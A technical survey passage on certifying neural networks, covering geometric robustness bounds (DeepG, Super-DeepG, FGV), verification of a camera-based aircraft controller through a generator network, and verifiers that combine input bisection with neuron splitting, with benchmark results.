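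DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) present in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, divides the range of angles into pieces and encloses each pixel's curve between two lines on each piece. In their example, one pixel of a digit varies as the angle φ runs from 0 to π/4. DeepG finds the lower line as follows:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a few sampled angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
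2. Find the line that lies on or below these points with the smallest average gap. This gives 1.07 − 0.90φ.
3. Bound how far the curve dips below the line between the samples. The answer is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
4. Lower the line by both amounts, to 0.97 − 0.90φ.

Step 3 is a branch-and-bound search that uses Lipschitz bounds. When several parameters vary, it uses the smear rule to choose which parameter to bisect and applies the monotonicity test. DeepG therefore bisects the parameters for each pixel before the verifier analyzes the network. Because the final bounds are linear in φ, the verifier can still cancel terms that come from different pixels.

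Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with interval arithmetic, using the same pieces for both. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each method certified.

| Images | Change | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | shift up to 2 pixels in both directions | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness | 0% | 34.0% |
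| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 2° and shearing up to 2% | 0% | 54.2% |

The interval method performs poorly partly because of the shape of the pixel-wise box and partly because it accumulates error at each step of the rotation formula.

### Smaller pieces or tighter bounds

With one parameter, a verifier can often make up for loose bounds by splitting the parameter's range into more pieces. The FGV verifier from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) does this with plain intervals on a graphics processor. The PWL method from *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tightens the bounds instead, by enclosing each pixel's curve between several lines on each side.

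In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) compare both with Super-DeepG, their version of DeepG for graphics processors. Super-DeepG replaces DeepG's linear programs with direct formulas. It was up to 526 times as fast as DeepG, though DeepG ran on a CPU. The percentages below are shares of 100 test images.

| Rotation | Method | Pieces | Certified | Seconds per image |
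|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30° | PWL | 10 | 91% | 28.3 |
| MNIST, up to 30° | Super-DeepG | 10 | 86% | 1.14 |
| MNIST, up to 30° | Super-DeepG | 60 | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | FGV | 1,000,000 | 23% | 44.4 |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | Super-DeepG | 20 | 65% | 1.90 |

On MNIST, PWL's tighter bounds certified more images with the same 10 pieces, but increasing the number to 60 helped more. The 98% includes every image that the network classifies correctly without rotation. Super-DeepG was faster with 60 pieces because smaller pieces need less careful pixel bounds. With the original settings, Super-DeepG took 8.54 seconds.

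In FGV's CIFAR-10 experiment, going from one million to ten million pieces took ten times as long and certified no more images. In theory, interval bounds keep improving as the pieces shrink, so rounding may explain the lack of improvement. With ten million pieces, the rotation within one piece moves a pixel by less than a millionth of its width, which is about the resolution of 32-bit numbers.

FGV does much better on networks trained with its own bounds. On one such CIFAR-10 network, it certified 63% of the images with 100,000 pieces, and Super-DeepG matched this with 1,600. Both took about a second per image, so FGV could use about 60 times as many pieces without taking much longer. With two parameters, the basic count at order 1 suggests that FGV would need almost 4,000 times as many pieces to make up for the same difference in tightness.

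Training also mattered for a driving network with 39,600 inputs, which Yang and colleagues tested with rotations of up to 2°. After ordinary training, FGV could only bound the steering angle to a range 180° wide. The bounds on each piece were too loose to give a useful result, even though only one dimension varied. After training with FGV's bounds, the average range was 5.4°.

Mohapatra and colleagues found that verifying rotation with their bounds could require about 40,000 pieces. To reduce this work, their tool, Semantify-NN, computes each neuron's range on each of 100 small pieces, merges the ranges, and builds one relaxation for the whole group. On a small convolutional digit network, groups 0.5° wide let it certify rotations of up to 43.3° on average, compared with 0.17° without dividing the rotation range. The smallest rotation that a grid search found to cause a misclassification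 averaged 48.0°.

These tools generally divide the parameter range into equal pieces in advance. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) describes VeeP, which sets the size of each piece according to whether verification succeeded on earlier ones, so it can use large pieces where the slack is large.

### Images from a generator

No simple formula describes everything a camera might see from a moving aircraft, so Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, train a network to produce the images. (Sydney Katz, who led this work, is not the Katz of Reluplex.) Their controller steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. It receives an 8 × 16 pixel image and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, in meters, and its heading error θ, in degrees. The steering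 angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The generator takes p, θ and two latent values that represent details such as which dashes of the centre line are visible. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, using a second network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. They then trained a smaller ReLU network to reproduce its output, because verifiers handle such networks more easily. Joining this smaller network to the controller reduces the number of inputs from 128 to 4.

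The proof divides the inputs at two levels. Katz and colleagues cut the ranges of p and θ into 128 parts each, which makes 16,384 cells. In each cell, they bisect the joined network's inputs and use DeepZ, a zonotope method, to bound the output over each box, until they know the lowest and highest steering angles to within 0.0001. From these, they compute which cells the aircraft could reach next. Every step allows all the latent values, so the proof still holds if the details of the image change between steps.

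The analysis proved that if the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10°, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. It also proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions with a small heading error, but it could not rule out leaving the runway for starts near the edge and pointing outward.

Having only four inputs was not enough to make verification easy. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the original camera images had 200 × 360 pixels in color, and that Katz and colleagues shrank both the images and the generator to make verification tractable. The leading verifiers still outperform the rest on networks that generate images, as the 2026 competition's results on the cGAN benchmark showed.

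### Images the generator cannot produce

The proof covers only images the generator can produce. A real camera may see a skid mark or a shadow that no combination of the four inputs creates, and the proof does not limit what the controller does then. Katz and colleagues also restricted the latent values to between −0.8 and 0.8, instead of −1 and 1, which leaves out 36% of the latent square, because the generator often produced flawed images near the edges.

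They acknowledge the limitation and propose a way to measure it. For each training image, they use a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce, then report the share of these images that have a match within a given distance. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. The measure exposed a serious fault in another small generator, which they had trained directly against the second network. It missed large parts of the centre-line dashes, and its distances were clearly larger. Restricting the latent values barely changed the result for the generator they used.

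This is a useful check on the generator, but it does not extend the proof to real images. The controller could still react differently to a real image and its closest generated match, however similar they look. Adding a small pixel-wise box around every generated image would cover nearby real ones, but it would bring back 128 independent dimensions. Katz and colleagues leave this combination to future work. All their training images come from a 200-meter stretch of one simulated runway, so a high score is not evidence about other weather or times of day.

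## Combining input cuts with neuron splits

Most of the verifiers described so far use one kind of split for a whole proof. But a single neuron can make bisection fail even with only two inputs, and activation splitting alone does not narrow the input box. Verifiers combine the two in three ways: some choose one kind of split for each problem, some choose again at every subproblem, and some turn the constraint from one kind of split into a cut of the other kind.

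### A property that bisection cannot settle

Hjort and Rezine give an example with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. The network computes

x + max(y − x, 0),

which equals the larger of x and y. The property is that the output is at most 1. Only one neuron is unstable, the one that receives y − x.

Take the box in the upper right corner, where both inputs lie between 1 − δ and 1. There y − x ranges from −δ to δ, so the upper line of Neurify's relaxation is ½(y − x + δ). Adding x gives

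output ≤ ½(x + y + δ) ≤ 1 + δ/2.

However often the verifier bisects, some box still contains the corner (1, 1), and the upper bound on the output over that box stays above 1. A linear program over the triangle relaxation does no better, because the triangle has the same upper side. Bisection fails because the network's true maximum equals the property's limit of 1, which leaves no slack. If the property allowed outputs up to 1.01, alternating cuts along x and y would prove it with 18 boxes.

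Activation splitting cuts the input space along the diagonal y = x, and that single cut settles the original property. The neuron is active above the diagonal, where the output is y, and inactive below it, where the output is x.

### Slanted cuts in DCut

Hjort and Rezine's verifier, DCut, makes such cuts in the input space. It is built on ReluVal but uses Neurify's relaxation, which bounds each neuron below by an expression L and above by an expression U, both linear in the inputs. When a proof fails, DCut takes the following steps.

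1. Pick an unstable neuron, using a score based on its bounds and weights.
2. Divide the inputs into up to three pieces. Where L ≥ 0 the neuron is certainly active, where U ≤ 0 it is certainly inactive, and where L ≤ 0 ≤ U its state is still undecided.
3. For each piece, choose new coordinates for the input space, one of them perpendicular to the cut, and find their limits with linear programs.
4. Put a linear layer in front of the network that converts the new coordinates back to the original inputs, and compute symbolic bounds on the new box.
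5. Compute the bounds once more in the original coordinates, keeping every neuron state found so far.

The linear programs contain only the inputs and the cuts made so far, so they are far smaller than a linear program for the whole network.

In the example, the new coordinates are s = (y − x)/√2 and t = (x + y)/√2. On the piece above the diagonal, s runs from 0 to 0.71 and t from 0 to 1.41. These ranges form a tilted rectangle with twice the area of the triangle it covers, and the output can still reach 1.5 on it, the same limit as before the cut. But s ≥ 0 makes the neuron active, so in the second pass, which uses the original coordinates, the output is y and therefore at most 1. Fixing the neuron's state is enough to complete this proof, so an ordinary activation split would also have worked. The tilted box is useful only when it also stabilizes other neurons or tightens their ranges.

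On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of the instances. On one instance of property 1, DCut proved 17,532 subproblems and ReluVal proved 621,592. On one instance of property 3, DCut proved 64 and ReluVal proved 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.59% of the instances, which Hjort and Rezine attribute to the linear programs.

The reduction in subproblems may not come entirely from the slanted cuts, because the published version of ReluVal lacks Neurify's relaxation. A comparison with Neurify, which has the same relaxation and splits on neurons, would show the effect of the cuts more clearly.

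DCut is also not guaranteed to terminate. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, L equals U and the undecided piece is only the surface of the cut. In later layers the undecided piece can be thick, and the neuron remains unstable on it. Hjort and Rezine suspect their cuts help most when a property depends on a strong correlation between some inputs. They suggest using a faster method for other problems.

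### Splitting layer by layer

An older verifier, LayerSAR, never produces an undecided piece. It splits only in the first layer that still has an unstable neuron (Yin, Chen and colleagues, *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement*, 2022). All earlier neurons are stable, so the value entering a neuron in this layer is an exact linear function of the inputs. Splitting on that neuron therefore gives two cases that don't overlap, and the neuron is stable in both. If d neurons are unstable at the start, no branch of the search needs more than d splits.

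LayerSAR then uses the split to shrink the input box. It keeps a list of linear constraints on the inputs and solves two linear programs for each input variable, one for the smallest value that the constraints allow and one for the largest. The result is a box aligned with the original input axes. Besides the splits, the list includes a constraint from the property itself, which keeps only the inputs where the linear bound doesn't already prove the property.

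In the paper's own example, the property's constraint shrinks the input box enough to make the neuron split unnecessary. Two inputs, x and y, lie between 0 and 1. The first neuron receives 3x − 2y, the second receives the first one's output plus 1, and the network's output is minus the second neuron's output. The property is that the output is at most 0. The first pass gives the upper bound 2y − 3x − 1, which reaches 1 at x = 0, y = 1, so the property remains unproved where 2y − 3x > 1. This constraint contradicts the first neuron's active case, 3x − 2y > 0, so LayerSAR drops that case. In the inactive case, the linear programs shrink the box to x ≤ ⅓ and y ≥ ½, and the next pass completes the proof. The property's constraint alone gives the same smaller box, and 3x − 2y is never positive on it.

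Yin and colleagues ran LayerSAR on properties 1 to 4 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks. It settled all 180 instances in 188 seconds, compared with 400 seconds for nnenum and 527 for Venus2, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They also tested LayerSAR with one part replaced at a time, without a time limit.

| Version of LayerSAR | Settled | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 180 | 188 |
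| Neurons chosen by dependencies within a layer | 160 | 4,978 |
| Neurons chosen by gradient | 159 | 7,066 |
| Neurons chosen at random | 163 | 73,241 |
| Only the first input's range refined | 180 | 436,330 |

When LayerSAR tightened only one input instead of all five (last row), the number of subproblems rose from 1.2 million to 1.5 billion. Most of a neuron split's value in this design therefore comes from tightening the input box.

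The comparison with other ways of choosing neurons is less fair, because those versions sometimes ran out of splits. They could split each neuron only once, and a split in a later layer may leave the neuron unstable under LayerSAR's rules. But on property 1, where every version settled all 45 instances, splitting in the first unstable layer was still 12 times as fast as the best alternative.

With 784 inputs, each refinement requires solving 1,568 linear programs. On digit images, LayerSAR proved most of the safe cases at small perturbations, but its results dropped sharply as the perturbations grew. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to LayerSAR's bounds, which are looser than those of nnenum and Venus2.

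### How Clip-and-Verify uses a constraint

*Clip-and-Verify*, added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, does much the same thing without a linear programming solver. Its relaxed clipping procedure shrinks the input box, and its complete clipping procedure tightens the bounds on individual neurons.

Suppose every input that still matters satisfies

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c ≤ 0.

To clip input i, relaxed clipping gives every other term its smallest possible value. If aᵢ is positive, this yields

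xᵢ ≤ (−c − smallest total of the other terms)/aᵢ.

If aᵢ is negative, the same formula gives a lower limit. The result is the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs. If the smallest value of the left side is above zero, the subproblem contains no inputs and the verifier can drop it. This removes many of the impossible cases that activation splitting creates.

The paper works through a network with x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. The values entering its two neurons are

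z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

The output f is the first neuron's output minus the second's, and the property to verify is f ≥ 0. Over the whole box, z₁ ranges from −2 to 22 and z₂ from −13 to 5, so both neurons are unstable. The lower bound on f is about −3.17.

If we now split on the first neuron, its inactive case has z₁ ≤ 0. In that case, relaxed clipping gives x₁ ≤ 7x₂ − 6 ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ (x₁ + 6)/7 ≥ 5/7. The box loses about 94% of its area, and the upper limit on z₂ falls from 5 to −2.71, so the second neuron is inactive too.

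Complete clipping keeps the original box and bounds z₂ under the constraint directly. Because z₁ ≤ 0, subtracting any positive multiple of z₁ from z₂ can only raise it. Subtracting 5z₁ cancels x₁ and leaves

z₂ ≤ z₂ − 5z₁ = 34x₂ − 37 ≤ −3,

which is the exact maximum. Every positive multiplier gives a valid limit, and the best one is either zero or a value at which some input cancels. The procedure therefore only has to sort n candidates and find the best. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

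Either procedure can verify this case. The paper reports a bound of −2 after relaxed clipping, but only because it fixes the lower line of the first neuron's relaxation at z₁. With 0 as the lower line, which is equally valid, the bound on f is 0 and the property holds.

On an ACAS Xu instance, the sorting procedure took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for the Gurobi solver limited to 10 iterations, and the average errors were similar. Stopping before the best multipliers are found makes the bounds looser, but they remain sound.

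Relaxed clipping replaces the region left by a constraint with the smallest axis-aligned box around it, so a constraint can remove much of the input region without shrinking the box. In the max(x, y) network, the constraint y ≥ x removes half the unit square, but the smallest box around the remaining triangle is still the whole square. The problem gets worse with more inputs. If n inputs range from 0 to 1 and the constraint is x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ s, the box shrinks only when s is below 1, which means the constraint must leave less than 1/n! of the volume. That limit is 1/2 for two inputs and 1/120 for five. Complete clipping avoids this problem because it never replaces the remaining region with a box.

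### Where the constraints come from

During input bisection, the constraint comes from the last bound on f, as in LayerSAR. Clipping each half separately helps because the same constraint often removes more from the two smaller boxes than from the original box.

A property with several conditions yields several constraints. ACAS Xu property 3 holds if any one of the four turn scores is below the score for "clear of conflict". An input therefore remains unverified only if the bounds fail for all four turns, so the verifier can clip with all four constraints together. *Clip-and-Verify* describes this for conditions joined by "and", but it would be unsound there because an input remains unverified if any one bound fails.

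During activation splitting, the constraints come from the splits. In a later layer, the verifier has only expressions L and U that bound the value z entering a neuron from below and above. An input with z ≥ 0 must satisfy U ≥ 0, and an input with z ≤ 0 must satisfy L ≤ 0. Inputs with L ≤ 0 ≤ U satisfy both constraints, so they stay in both clipped boxes, whereas DCut would put them in a third piece. This overlap duplicates some work, but there are only two subproblems, and the neuron's state is fixed in each.

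The verifier can also reuse the linear expressions from its first pass by evaluating them on the smaller box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing all the intermediate bounds.

### Gains with input bisection

The developers tested clipping with bisection on three competition benchmarks: ACAS Xu, LSNC (neural controllers) and nn4sys (networks used inside computer systems). The table gives total times, and numbers of subproblems in millions.

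| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 115 s, 142.3 | 98 s, 66.4 | 84 s, 5.3 |
| ACAS Xu | 281 s, 7.2 | 150 s, 2.6 | 169 s, 1.5 |
| nn4sys | 1,581 s, 4.4 | 1,166 s, 2.3 | 2,846 s, 2.1 |

Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems on LSNC by 96%, but cut the running time by only 27%. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but took almost twice as long as no clipping. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three benchmarks.

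With clipping, the verifier proved 139 ACAS Xu instances instead of 138, and the same number on the other two benchmarks. Two hard instances account for almost all the time saved on ACAS Xu. Relaxed clipping reduced the time for one from 19.2 seconds to 2.6. The other took 7.7 seconds with relaxed clipping but timed out without clipping. The total of 281 seconds without clipping seems to include about 120 seconds for that timeout. The remaining instances averaged 1.03 seconds with or without relaxed clipping.

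The benefit is clearer on Lyapunov conditions that take days to verify. For a quadrotor with six state variables, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. On a version with a larger certified region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

### Gains with activation splitting

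The developers added complete clipping to β-CROWN and to BICCOS, a verifier that derives additional constraints from its own search, and tested the combinations on image classifiers. The table gives the number of properties proved. The last column is an upper bound on the number any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With clipping | BICCOS | With clipping | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
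| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping adds more proofs with neuron splits than with bisection, although the gains are modest. With β-CROWN on CIFAR-100, the average number of subproblems per proved property fell from 1,536 to 153, but the average time only from 8.2 to 6.6 seconds. On TinyImageNet, the subproblems fell from 831 to 188, but the time rose from 8.7 to 9.5 seconds. These averages include only proved properties, so the slower average on TinyImageNet may partly reflect harder proofs that β-CROWN could not complete without clipping.

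Clipping every neuron takes too long on large networks. The verifier therefore ranks unstable neurons by the part of BaBSR's score that measures relaxation error, and clips only the highest-ranked ones. On TinyImageNet, clipping 20 neurons per layer took 15.1 seconds per instance and produced 342 subproblems. Clipping every neuron reduced the subproblems to 278 but took 22.7 seconds. On the small LSNC networks, clipping every neuron was fastest.

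### One choice for the whole problem

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can divide a problem either by input or by neuron. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, describe this mode, called split-and-conquer:

1. Divide the problem into several subproblems and give each the same time limit.
2. Run the solver on each subproblem, and stop if it finds a counterexample.
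3. If the solver runs out of time, divide that subproblem into N parts, put them in the queue with a longer limit, and continue.

Each timeout wastes the solver's work, but Wu and colleagues prove that if the property is true and the first division makes at least N parts, fewer than 1/N of the calls can time out.

When Marabou divides by input, it can cut the longest edge or use a slower rule that samples the network. Both do reasonably well on ACAS Xu. When it divides by neuron, it prefers neurons in early layers whose polarity,

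(u + l)/(u − l),

is close to zero. A neuron with limits −4 and 4 has polarity 0. With limits −1 and 9 it is 0.8, and the active case is likely to be almost as hard as the original problem. Balance matters because the parts run in parallel. Two parts that take 10 and 300 seconds need as much computation as two that take 150 and 160, but on two processors the second pair finishes in 160 seconds instead of 300. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) extends polarity to neurons that output only the sign of their input.

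Marabou's input division already combines both kinds of split. It cuts the input box into coarse pieces, and the Reluplex procedure then splits on neurons within each piece where necessary. This would verify the max(x, y) network without any slanted cuts, because the solver can split the network's one unstable neuron.

The choice between the two modes usually depends on the number of inputs, but the activation function also matters. Wu and colleagues report their largest gains on networks that process images. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that input splitting works with any activation function, including smooth ones such as tanh, which do not become linear when a neuron's range is fixed. Choosing the mode once, before the search, adds no computation during the search, but the verifier then uses the same kind of split even on subproblems where the other would work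 better.

### Choosing again at each subproblem

A verifier can use either an input cut or a neuron split at every step of branch and bound, as Lu and Kumar point out in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019). The parts from either kind of split together cover their parent, so the proof is sound whatever the order of the splits. The hard part is comparing an input cut with a neuron split.

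The usual scores for input cuts and neuron splits are not directly comparable. BaBSB estimates the bound after each input cut, while BaBSR estimates how much one neuron contributes to the current bound. A verifier could run both, take the best few candidates of each kind and compute actual bounds for the subproblems they create. This would require bounding several subproblems that the verifier then discards.

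CLIPPER, the verifier for control systems, chooses between an input cut and a neuron split at each subproblem by comparing gradients, all computed in one backward pass. But as Akinwande and colleagues describe the rule, unlike smear, it does not multiply the gradient by the width of the range, so the choice can depend on the units of the state variables. This is another reason to be careful with the finding that CLIPPER never chose a neuron split on its test problems.

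The table compares the additional computation per subproblem, leaving out the bounds that every verifier needs anyway.

| Design | Additional computation | With 5 inputs | With 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou: one choice per problem | none, apart from calls that time out | – | – |
| CLIPPER: a choice per subproblem | one backward pass | 1 pass | 1 pass |
| BaBSB and BaBSR scores together | two estimates per input and one pass | 10 estimates, 1 pass | 1,568 estimates, 1 pass |
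| DCut: neuron bounds become slanted cuts | two small linear programs per coordinate | 10 programs | 1,568 programs |
| LayerSAR: neuron splits shrink the box | two linear programs per input | 10 programs | 1,568 programs |
| Relaxed clipping | one formula per input and constraint | 5 formulas | 784 formulas |
| Complete clipping | one sort per neuron limit and constraint | sorts of 5 numbers | sorts of 784 numbers |

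An even simpler rule would use the number of unstable neurons, which the verifier already has. By the rough estimate for images, splitting one of k unstable neurons removes more error than bisecting one of n inputs when k is below 2n. With five inputs, the verifier would bisect until fewer than ten neurons were unstable, then split those. At most 2⁹ = 512 activation patterns would remain in each box, so the verifier would finish every box even with zero slack. On the max(x, y) network, k is 1 and 2n is 4, so the verifier would split the neuron immediately. None of the verifiers in the table uses this rule.
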